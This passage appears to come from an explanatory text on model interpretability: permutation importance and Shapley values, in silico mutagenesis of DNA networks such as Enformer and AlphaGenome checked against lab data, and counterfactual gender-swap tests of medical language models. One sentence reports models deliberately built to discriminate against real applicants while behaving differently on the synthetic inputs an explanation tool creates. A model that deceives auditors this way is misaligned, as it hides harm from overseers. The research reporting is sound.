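where L is the loss and yᵢ is the correct answer for record i. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), the example is a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 records with ten variables and computed the correct answer as a linear function of them. The first five variables had the same coefficient, 1, and the first two were strongly correlated. A linear model gave all five about the same importance. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and small neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a variable with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the variables were independent, the three kinds of model gave similar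 results. So the distortion requires both correlated variables and a flexible model, which has to extrapolate to combinations of values missing from its training data. In a forest, such a combination can be grouped with very different records. Neural networks trained on similar data give different outputs for these combinations.

One remedy is to shuffle conditionally, so that each record gets a value that fits its other variables. Another is to drop or shuffle the variable and train a new model. Both lower the scores of related variables. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one leaves 19% of the other's variance unexplained, so in a linear model conditional shuffling gives about a fifth of the importance that ordinary shuffling does. If two variables were exact copies, each would score 0. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing pairs of variables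 together, which requires more training runs.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the same criticism of Shapley values. In one experiment, each record had 20 noisy readings of a hidden value, either 0 or 1, and in 1% of the records the first five readings followed the opposite value. A tree-based detector found all these outliers. A correct explanation should give the five odd readings the largest credits. Marginal replacement failed to do this for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different records creates new outliers. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors, but Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution to draw from, which people working with real data don't.

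They also show how marginal credits can hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the input for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, and the conditional credits stayed similar, but the marginal credit for sex fell to zero. Kumar and colleagues describe a more deliberate trick by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real applicants but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates.

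The zero in the census experiment is correct for the sex input itself, because changing it no longer changed the output. The zero is misleading only as evidence that the network treats men and women alike. But conditional credit can't prove discrimination either. If a network uses only income, sex will still get some conditional credit wherever men and women have different incomes, whether or not the network has learned to use income as a stand-in for sex.

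The underlying disagreement is about when two networks count as the same. If x₂ always equals x₁, the networks f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output for every real applicant. Conditional replacement gives both networks credits of (0.5, 0.5), while marginal replacement gives (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Frye and colleagues think a difference that never affects a real person should not appear in the explanation, but an engineer who needs to know what happens when the tax office's data feed breaks would want to see it.

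### Objections to both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional replacement a catch-22. Marginal replacement forces the network to extrapolate, while exact conditional replacement requires the examiner to use further models to estimate the distribution of the missing variables for each of 2^d sets.

Conditional credits also depend on which variables the examiner lists. Suppose income and guarantor are independent in the OR network, and the guarantor is recorded again in a second column. Each of the three variables can now complete the approval only by coming first, so income's share of the credit falls from a half to a third even though the bank's decisions haven't changed.

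Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye also proposed, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ and x₂ are copies, whichever one causes the other gets all the credit. This keeps redundant effects from receiving credit, but the examiner has to know the direction of causation, and a mistake about it can completely change the answer.

Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even when all the variables are independent. If a model multiplies its inputs and each has a mean of 0, every input gets the same credit, whatever its value. The credits therefore don't show which input is unusually large, although equal shares seem defensible because replacing any one input with its average makes the product 0, so all the inputs are equally necessary.

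A more practical objection is that applicants can't tell from a credit how to raise their scores. Suppose the score is f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0, and an applicant with x = 1 scores 2, so x has a credit of 2. This is the highest possible score, so any change in x would lower it, but the applicant might take the credit to mean that raising x further would help. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and trusted it too much.

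Chen and colleagues reply that the two kinds of replacement are useful for different purposes, so having both is not a defect. This is a good answer to the catch-22, but it doesn't address the last two examples, where marginal and conditional credits are identical.

### A decisive input with no credit

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) raises a different objection, based on logic. It calls a set of inputs sufficient if fixing those inputs at their present values guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. The paper argues that an importance score should at least rank relevant inputs above irrelevant ones, and that Shapley values sometimes fail to do this.

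Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, fixing x₁ guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 when x₁ is known and to 1.25 when only x₂ is known. Knowing x₁ therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its credit, the average of the two, is 0 even though it determines the output. Knowing x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so x₂ gets all the credit, 0.25, despite being irrelevant.

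The two inputs are independent, so marginal and conditional replacement give the same result. Leave-one-out does better here, because changing x₁ moves the output by 0.5 and changing x₂ doesn't move it.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the ways this can happen: an irrelevant input can receive non-zero credit, a relevant one can receive zero credit, an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one, and the first two failures can occur together. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to arbitrarily many yes-or-no functions. The proofs show that such functions exist, but not how often trained networks behave this way.

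A defender of Shapley values can reply that the credits explain the difference between this output, 1, and the average, 0.75. Adding x₁ raises the value in one order and lowers it in the other, so its two contributions cancel. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader may still take a credit of 0 to mean "this input didn't matter". Reporting the separate contributions along with their average would reveal the cancellation, just as looking at individual patients revealed Baxt's two peaks.

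The logical definition also has drawbacks. A set is sufficient only if the guarantee holds for every combination of the other inputs, even unrealistic ones, so the network's answer for a pregnant man can affect whether an input counts as relevant for a real patient. Checking the guarantee can also take a lot of computation, as Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace v with a function based on sufficiency. For example, if a set scores 1 when it is sufficient and 0 otherwise, x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0.

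### Matching the replacement to the question

Both kinds of replacement were still in use in 2026. Much like Chen and colleagues, Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values for debugging a model and conditional values for measuring what is predictive in the data. They also cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who preferred conditional values for managing risk.

| Question | What to compute |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does this network respond to? | Marginal credits |
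| Which variables carry information about its score? | Conditional credits |
| Why did this applicant score worse than one who passed? | Credits with the passing applicant's values as replacements |
| Would a particular change alter the decision? | One run with that change |

Conditional credits are informative about the actual outcome, such as who defaults, only if the network predicts it well. Frye and colleagues tested this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these ten variables and measured how much accuracy each variable added on average. The results agreed with the conditional credits of the original forest.

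In practice, the choice often depends on the software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version for models built from decision trees, use marginal replacement by default. Packages for conditional credits also exist, but they lacked confidence intervals with proven coverage. The paper provides such intervals for a score averaged over the whole dataset. The word "marginal" can also mislead, because in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), "marginal importance" means how well a variable predicts by itself. Under that definition, a copy of a variable scores as high as the original.

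Researchers have also continued to look for ways to avoid impossible inputs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three replacements for ordinary shuffling that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) considers asymmetric Shapley values for data with many genes. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), conditional credits may not make rankings of correlated variables any more stable, but the paper's experiment tested only the marginal mode of the SHAP software.

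Credit scoring has moved towards the third row of the table. When a lender refuses an application and has to give reasons, it is often useful to compare the applicant with someone who passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes reasons for refusal in this way, and separately works out when a model's credits match the evidence in the data. For them to match, the model must give the true probabilities and the replacement must be conditional.

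The examiner must also average probabilities, not log odds. Suppose an applicant whose income is unknown is equally likely to have a default risk of 1% or 50%. The average risk is 25.5%, but averaging the log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives about 9%. The credit for learning the income therefore depends on which average the examiner uses, even when the examiner has drawn every replacement from the right people.

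## DNA networks tested against measured mutations

When a network reads DNA, a laboratory can repeat the examiner's edit in the real world. The examiner changes one letter of the input and records how the output changes, and the laboratory changes the same letter in a real piece of DNA and measures the true effect. A bank can't do this with a loan application, because it can't give the applicant a higher income and wait to see whether the loan gets repaid.

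DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letters, A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, only 2% of which code for proteins. Much of the control over genes happens in the other 98%, where proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns of letters, or motifs, and turn nearby genes up or down. A gene's activity, or expression, is the amount of RNA that a cell copies from it.

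Enformer, a leading network of this kind from 2021, reads the 196,608 DNA letters around the point where a gene starts and predicts 5,313 laboratory measurements on human cells and tissues, including gene activity. Its developers trained it on the reference genome, a standard human sequence, so its training data contained only one version of the DNA around each human gene.

### Changing every letter

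In silico mutagenesis, which means mutation by computer, is the leave-one-out idea applied to DNA:

1. Run the network on the original sequence.
2. Change the first letter to each of the other three in turn, run the network each time, and subtract the original output.
3. Change the letter back and do the same at every other position.

A sequence of L letters takes 3L + 1 runs. For a stretch of four letters, TGAC, inside a longer sequence with an output of 5.0, the twelve differences might look like this (the numbers are invented):

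| Original letter | Changed to A | Changed to C | Changed to G | Changed to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | |
| G | −2.0 | −2.2 | | −1.9 |
| A | | −2.4 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| C | −0.1 | | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Any change to the G or the A lowers the output by about 2, so these two letters probably belong to a motif that raises it. In the last row, only the change to T matters, perhaps because it completes a stronger motif.

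For Enformer's full input, the table takes 589,825 runs. AlphaGenome, a newer network from Google DeepMind, reads about a million letters, so a full table takes about 3.1 million runs. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that scoring one change takes less than a second on one graphics chip, so a full table could take up to 36 days. Examiners therefore usually mutate only a short stretch, or only the letters that differ between people. Google DeepMind has since made much of this work unnecessary by publishing the predicted effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the genome in *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026).

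Choosing a replacement value is much less of a problem for DNA than for photographs, because the replacement is another real letter rather than a grey patch, and many such changes occur in living people. But changing one letter at a time still misses interactions between letters, as changing one input at a time did in the loan example. Testing every pair of changes in Enformer's input would take about 174 billion runs.

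Avsec and colleagues give an example of such an interaction. Some leukaemias involve a small DNA insertion that makes a nearby gene, TAL1, more active. In the normal sequence, AlphaGenome predicted that no single-letter change within 40 letters of the insertion site would affect TAL1. With the insertion in place, it predicted effects from changes to the motif created by the insertion and to an existing motif nearby. A table for the normal sequence alone would show neither effect.

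### Where the right answers come from

A reporter assay is one way to measure a mutation's true effect. The review *Computational and experimental strategies for functional validation of non-coding variants* describes how researchers place a stretch of DNA in front of the gene for luciferase, a protein that gives off light, and put the construct into cells. The amount of light shows how strongly the stretch turns the gene on. Repeating the test with one letter changed shows the effect of that change. Massively parallel reporter assays test thousands of sequences at once by giving each a short DNA tag and counting the tags in the RNA.

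Researchers can check an entry in the mutagenesis table against such a measurement. If the network predicts that changing G to A lowers activity but the cells become brighter, the network is wrong. The comparison isn't perfect, because the assay takes the DNA out of its normal surroundings. Changing a letter that matters only in combination with a distant part of the chromosome may have no effect in the assay.

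The second source of answers is natural variation between people. Researchers sequence the genomes of several hundred people, measure the activity of a gene in each, and look for positions where people with one letter tend to have higher activity than people with another. Such a position is called an expression quantitative trait locus, or eQTL. Here the DNA is in its normal place, but people inherit neighbouring letters together in blocks. A letter with no effect can therefore appear to raise a gene's activity because it usually accompanies one that does. A statistical method called fine-mapping estimates how likely each letter in the block is to be the cause.

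An examiner can use population data without identifying the cause by giving the network each person's whole sequence around a gene and checking whether the predicted activity is higher in people whose measured activity is higher. Two large-scale studies published in *Nature Genetics* in 2023 did this.

### Hundreds of people, thousands of genes

*Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested Enformer on people whose brain tissue and genomes had been analysed. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) tested four networks on cell lines grown from people's white blood cells. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome, so both teams ran each network once per copy and averaged the outputs.

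| | Sasse and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 839 | 421 |
| Genes compared across people | 6,825 | 3,259 |
| Networks | Enformer, plus a small one of their own | Enformer, Basenji2, ExPecto, Xpresso |
| Enformer's correlation across genes | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Its average correlation across people | 0.01 | close to 0 |

The correlation across genes compares different genes in the reference genome, and it shows that Enformer predicts fairly well which genes are active. The correlation across people is computed for one gene at a time, and it shows that, on average, Enformer can't predict in which people a gene is more active.

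Enformer did much better or worse than average on some genes. For the gene DDX11, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured activity. About 80% of the variation in this gene's activity is heritable, so even a perfect prediction from DNA could reach only about √0.8 ≈ 0.89. In silico mutagenesis showed that the prediction relied on a single DNA letter, the same one that fine-mapping had identified. For GSTM3, however, the correlation was −0.49, so people with higher predicted activity tended to have lower measured activity.

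Sasse and colleagues found 598 genes whose predictions had a statistically significant relationship with the measurements. The direction was wrong for 195 of these genes (33%) and for 80 of the 184 genes with a known causal letter (43%), compared with about half if the direction were guessed.

The DNA did contain some useful information that Enformer missed. PrediXcan, an older method, fits a separate linear model to each gene using data from many people. On 1,570 genes, its average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.02 for Enformer, and none of its significant predictions had the wrong direction. PrediXcan benefits from training on differences between people, but it can't predict the effect of a letter change absent from its training data. Enformer can take any sequence, which is the main reason to use such a network.

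Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in all four of their networks. For the gene SNHG5, however, predictions from three networks correlated negatively with the gene's activity across people, while those from the fourth correlated positively. The four networks' results generally agreed more on the strength of the correlation than on its direction. The networks seem to detect that a difference in the DNA matters without reliably predicting whether it raises or lowers the gene's activity.

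### How a good score can hide wrong directions

Differences between genes are much larger than differences between people, so a network can get nearly all of the first right and all of the second wrong. In this invented example, the numbers are levels of activity:

| Gene | Measured, Ann | Measured, Ben | Predicted, Ann | Predicted, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Q | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
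| R | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

For each person, the correlation across the three genes is at least 0.98. Yet for every gene, the network predicts higher activity in the wrong person.

Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction* that networks predicting gene expression score highly largely because they can distinguish genes that are switched on from those that are off. Reported performance is better in tissues where genes fall more clearly into these two groups. A doctor studying a disease is more likely to need the smaller differences among genes that are on.

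The training data make this hard to avoid. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, point out that a network trained on the reference genome gets no examples of variation at any position. It must infer the effect of changing a letter by comparing different genes, which differ in thousands of ways. Two people's DNA differs at only about one letter in a thousand, or about 200 of the 196,608 letters that Enformer reads.

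Comparisons between genes can also be misleading about cause. Suppose a motif lowers a gene's activity by 1 but occurs mainly in very active genes. Genes with the motif average 8, and genes without it average 5. A network could learn to add 3 whenever the motif is present, and it would predict well for genes outside its training data. Deleting the motif from the input would lower the prediction by 3, but deleting it from the gene in a cell would raise the activity by 1.

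But this kind of mistake would make different networks err in the same direction, and the four networks often disagreed. Sasse and colleagues also looked for motifs that were especially common around the letters responsible for Enformer's errors and found none. Most of those letters weren't part of any coherent pattern in the mutagenesis results. Much of the error was therefore probably noise, with the network assigning letters small and fairly arbitrary effects that training did nothing to correct.

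### AlphaGenome's results

AlphaGenome has done better, matching or beating the strongest competing network in 25 of 26 comparisons on the effects of mutations in tests by Avsec and colleagues. One comparison used fine-mapped eQTLs as the answers. Given a randomly chosen change that raises a gene's activity and another that lowers it, AlphaGenome gives the first a higher score about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for Borzoi, the previous best. If each network is limited to a set of predictions that gets the direction right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the eQTLs and Borzoi 19%.

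AlphaGenome was much worse at predicting the size of an effect than its direction. Across 17,675 fine-mapped eQTLs, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects. When Avsec and colleagues compared only the sizes, the correlation fell to 0.10, so nearly all of the agreement came from predicting the direction correctly.

A laboratory mutated every letter of several regulatory stretches of DNA and measured the effects with a reporter assay. AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with those measurements, about the same as Borzoi's. The correlation rose to 0.65 when Avsec and colleagues fitted a lasso regression that combined many of the network's outputs. The higher figure is less of a test of the network alone, because the regression has to be trained on some of the measurements.

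An independent reporter assay gave a much worse result. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* compared AlphaGenome's predicted changes in RNA with measured changes in reporter activity and found a correlation of −0.17. The predictions were barely better than chance at separating variants that had an effect from those that didn't. The test was small, with 29 effective variants among 166, and a reporter doesn't quite measure the change in a gene's RNA inside its chromosome. Avsec and colleagues' reporter test had also used a different output, the predicted openness of the DNA to other molecules. But a user who picks the RNA output because it sounds closest to gene activity could get useless predictions.

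A network's score also depends on the quality of the answers it is checked against. Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, tested AlphaGenome and Borzoi on blood samples from 668 people in three ancestry groups. For ordinary eQTLs close to the start of a gene, the networks predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 50% to 55% of the time. Agreement was far better for fine-mapped eQTLs, where AlphaGenome's correlation with the measured effects reached 0.75 in African American and 0.80 in non-Hispanic white participants. Many ordinary eQTLs have no effect themselves but lie near the variant that does, so a network that correctly predicts no effect for them is marked wrong. Fine-mapping may also favour variants with large effects, which are probably easier to predict.

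Mistakes about which DNA letter is causal can't explain the failures of 2023, however. The tests on whole personal sequences didn't require knowing the causal letter, and Enformer got the direction wrong even for 43% of the genes where fine-mapping had identified one.

### AlphaGenome on personal genomes

Avsec and colleagues call prediction from personal genomes a known weakness of such networks, and had not yet tested AlphaGenome on it. Shen (2025) ran this test with data from 953 people in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*. Shen chose 300 genes that ranged from easy to hard for a linear model to predict, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual expression across people for each gene in each available tissue. Of the 3,430 correlations for each network, 971 (28%) were negative for AlphaGenome and 1,873 (55%) for Enformer.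 For one gene in lung tissue, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and 0.82 with AlphaGenome.

This is a large improvement, although simple models trained on each gene separately still did better on average. The 28% isn't directly comparable with Sasse and colleagues' 33%, because it includes correlations too weak to distinguish from 0.

In *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, Li, Luo and Huang (2026) tested AlphaGenome on the white-blood-cell data that Huang and colleagues had used. It was the best of the networks trained only on the reference genome, but its correlations across people were still modest. For the immune gene HLA-DQA1, it still predicted the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.15. These results are consistent with AlphaGenome's better record on fine-mapped letters, because a personal sequence includes every letter that differs, and errors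 add up if the network assigns an arbitrary effect to many of them.

Li and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on personal genomes, adding genomes and gene activity from 50 people to the training of several networks. For genes included in this training, the best network averaged a correlation of 0.19 on new people, and reached 0.74 for HLA-DQA1. For genes left out, the average stayed near 0, even with 250 people. *BEND 2.0* (2026) found the same pattern with simple linear models. It compared predictions from people's own DNA with predictions made after shuffling the DNA among people from the same population. Using each person's own DNA improved the correlation by up to 0.06 for genes in the training data, and by almost nothing in regions outside it.

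The networks thus seem to memorise which DNA letters go with high activity in a particular gene, much as PrediXcan does, without learning a rule that applies to other genes. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* reaches a similar conclusion about its own trained networks.

Li and colleagues improved predictions for genes left out of training by giving the network a second input, a measurement of how open each person's DNA is around the gene. The average correlation rose from about 0 to 0.13. But adding up the openness measurements without a network gave 0.14. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new measurement, which reflects conditions in the cell that these networks can't yet predict from the DNA.

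### Right about the network, wrong about the cell

The entry −2.0 in the first table is the exact difference between two runs of the network. If it is used to describe a cell, it is a prediction, and it can be wrong even if the examiner carried out the mutagenesis perfectly.

Sasse and colleagues used the first kind of statement to find out why the second kind failed. They calculated Enformer's response to each letter that differed between people. The sum of these responses closely approximated the network's full prediction for 95% of the genes they examined, so the probe described the network well. In 85% of 256 genes, five letters or fewer accounted for most of the predicted differences between people. Where the overall prediction had the wrong direction, nearly all of these letters had predicted effects opposite to those in the population data. GSTM3 had two such letters. The population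 data can be misleading about any single letter, because neighbouring letters may be responsible for its apparent effect, but a mismatch this consistent is strong evidence that Enformer predicted the effects in the wrong direction.

For GSTM3, in silico mutagenesis correctly showed how the network responded to mutations, but the network was wrong about the biology. Anyone who read the table as a list of what each letter does in the brain would have been misled, and a more accurate attribution method wouldn't have helped. Baxt also had to ask whether his unexpected clinical findings described his network correctly, and whether the network was right about patients. He couldn't settle the second question by experiment, because no hospital could give a patient rales.

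A laboratory measurement tests the network and the probe together. If it disagrees with the table, the examiner can rule out a faulty probe by running the network again on the exact sequence the laboratory used. Results that agree can still be misread. For example, if a gene has two interchangeable copies of a motif, breaking either one may have no effect in the network or in the cell, and someone could wrongly conclude that neither copy matters. To check whether a method reports what a network relies on, beyond the effects of single changes, the examiner needs data where the answer is known in advance, such as simulated data with planted effects.

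Correctly predicting a person's overall gene activity is weaker evidence than correctly predicting the effect of each mutation. Shen compared AlphaGenome with a random forest, trained on data from individual people, for the gene ABI3. Their predictions correlated almost equally well with measured activity across people (0.44 and 0.46). In silico mutagenesis showed that both relied most on the same DNA letter. But the random forest also relied on a second letter that hardly affected AlphaGenome, while AlphaGenome responded to two others that did not affect the forest. Both sets of results can accurately describe the models they came from, and the activity data can't show which is closer to the biology. To find out, a laboratory would have to change the three letters on which the models differ in cells, one at a time.

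## A patient's gender swapped in a medical question

For some edits to a text, we know in advance how a model's output should respond, whereas finding out what a DNA letter does in a cell takes laboratory work. For example, if a patient's illness has nothing to do with gender, changing "male" to "female" in the description should not change a language model's diagnosis.

### Stating the expected answer first

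Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a testing scheme called CheckList on this idea. (Ribeiro also co-designed LIME.) They borrowed it from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without reading its code. For each of CheckList's three kinds of test, the examiner states the expected result before running the network:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs for which the examiner knows the right output.
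- An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the output.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output one way, or at least not the other way.

"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" applied CheckList to commercial services that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The results below are for Google's service in late 2019, so they are now only of historical interest.

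| Test | Example | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | The label isn't "negative" | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | The label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1 | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | The text scores as more positive, by more than 0.1 | 34.6% |

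The last two kinds of test only require the examiner to know how the two outputs should compare, not the right label for the original tweet, so the examiner can run them on any unlabelled text.

Some of the tests revealed gender bias. A question-answering network read sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to answer who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the names were swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. Because the pattern reverses with the job, general confusion about negation can't explain it. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model that passes simple tests like these may still be unfair.

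An invariance failure is harder to interpret. Changing a person's name in a tweet made Google's service fail 15.1% of the time, and replacing one neutral word with another, such as "the" with "our", made it fail 16.2% of the time. The service seems to have been unstable under small edits in general, rather than especially sensitive to names.

### 137 changed diagnoses

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make this comparison systematically in *Compared to What?*. They used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, each with a description of a patient and four possible answers. They kept the 919 diagnosis questions in which gender is not clinically relevant. Then they swapped every gendered term and ran an 8-billion-parameter language model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on both versions of each question.

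Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's final answer in 137 questions, a flip rate of 14.9%. Paraphrasing one randomly chosen sentence in each question, with the gender unchanged, gave a flip rate of 14.1%, or 130 questions. The difference of seven questions is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.27). Without this comparison, the first flip rate would suggest that the model diagnoses men and women differently in about one case in seven.

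In a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swap flipped 7.4% of answers (68 questions) and the paraphrase flipped 6.0% (55 questions), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). This model changed its answers about half as often as the smaller one, but there was more evidence that gender itself affected them. The abstract of *Compared to What?* gives only the smaller model's result, so someone who reads only the abstract could wrongly conclude that gender made no difference in either model.

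### An edit changes more than the fact

An examiner can change a patient's gender in a prompt by, for example, replacing "male" with "female", changing only the pronouns or giving the patient another name. Each method also changes which words appear, how common they are and how the sentence divides into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. If the output changes, any of these differences could be the reason.

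In causal inference, an effect is well defined only if every version of a treatment gives the same result, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. Yang and colleagues argue that edits to prompts violate this assumption because each edit changes the wording along with the fact. The grey squares on photographs have a similar problem because they add edges. So do tests that plant a hint in a question to see whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

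Their remedy is a control edit, a change that should not matter, made to measure how much the output moves anyway. (Interviewers use control questions with people for a related purpose.) The control has to be about as large as the edit under study, so they make it as follows:

1. Count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the swapped version, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
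2. Ask another language model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the original by changing the same share of tokens without changing the meaning.
3. Measure the result and ask again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
4. If no attempt gets that close, keep the closest one that changes no more than the target.

In one example, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Her message has 58 tokens, and the gender swap changes one of them. The control also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

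Matching the size of the control paraphrase to that of the gender swap matters because larger paraphrases flip more answers. In a test with 100 patient descriptions, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers about whether the patient could manage at home, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A control that changes too much text can therefore hide a real effect of gender, and one that changes too little can make general instability look like an effect of gender.

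### Testing the difference

Each question goes through both edits, so the tests compare the edits question by question. Some measures give a value for every question. If d is how far an edit moved the output, the difference for question i is

Δᵢ = d(original, swapped) − d(original, paraphrased).

A paired t-test divides the average Δ by its standard error, s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the Δᵢ and N is the number of questions. A large positive result means the swap moved the output further than the paraphrase did.

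The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues use the bootstrap, as Baxt and White did for the heart-attack network. They resample the questions 10,000 times, keeping each question's two results together. The p-value is the share of samples in which the swap's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

Keeping each question's two results together makes the test more sensitive, because questions that flip under both edits, or under neither, add almost nothing to the uncertainty. Judging from p = 0.27, about 120 questions probably flipped under only one edit. If so, roughly half of the 137 questions that flipped under the swap also flipped under the paraphrase, presumably because the model's confidence in its answers was already low.

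The same rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.6 to +3.1 percentage points for the extra effect of gender. So the smaller model's result is compatible with no effect, but also with three extra changed diagnoses in every hundred. The data rule out gender as the cause of most of the 137 flips, but they don't rule out a smaller effect.

### When a probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85

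The flip rate, like the bank's yes-or-no decision, misses any change in probability that doesn't cross the threshold. If a model recommends a clinic visit with probability 0.95 for a man and 0.85 for an otherwise identical woman, the flip rate doesn't count this difference, even though the probability of not recommending a visit is three times as high for the woman.

Divergence measures compare the probabilities directly. If P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

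KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · log₂(P(k) / Q(k)).

It is 0 if nothing changes and has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both distributions with their average, M:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

This lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on which version comes first.

| Probability of "yes" before | After | Flip? | KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | No | 0.073 | 0.021 |
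| 0.51 | 0.49 | Yes | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

The second change is tiny but counts as a full flip. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that the divergences often detected moderate effects when the flip rate did little better than chance. But like ContextCite, the divergences need the model's output probabilities, and next-token probabilities give little information about an open-ended answer. The divergences also have no sign, so they can't show whether a change favoured women or men.

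### A triage study with a control added

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 36 medical students. For each patient, both groups answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed something such as a lab test or a referral. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedges such as "maybe", or added colourful language such as "wow". The paper concludes that gender and style affected the models more than the students.

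It bases this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original tells one about the answer to the edited version:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log₂[ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

where a and b are the two answers. Gourabathina and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign of more stable decisions. But mutual information is also low when the answers hardly vary. A model that says "yes" to 99 patients out of 100 and never changes an answer scores 0.08. Students who say "yes" half the time and change a fifth of their answers, equally in both directions, score 0.28, so the perfectly stable model looks less stable than they do. The models' answers were in fact nearly constant on two of the three questions, "no" to managing at home and "yes" to tests, which could account for part of the reported gap.

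Yang and colleagues tested whether the edits affected models more than matched paraphrases did, using 100 of the patient descriptions and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They didn't retest the comparison with students. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. To limit false positives, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 12, the number of tests for each measure and model.

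Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Colourful language flipped answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than its paraphrases did. This result needs some caution, because adding colour often changes more than half of a message, and some of the paraphrases couldn't change as much. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question. The paraphrases for the gender edits matched them well in size, with 196 of 200 within half a point of the target.

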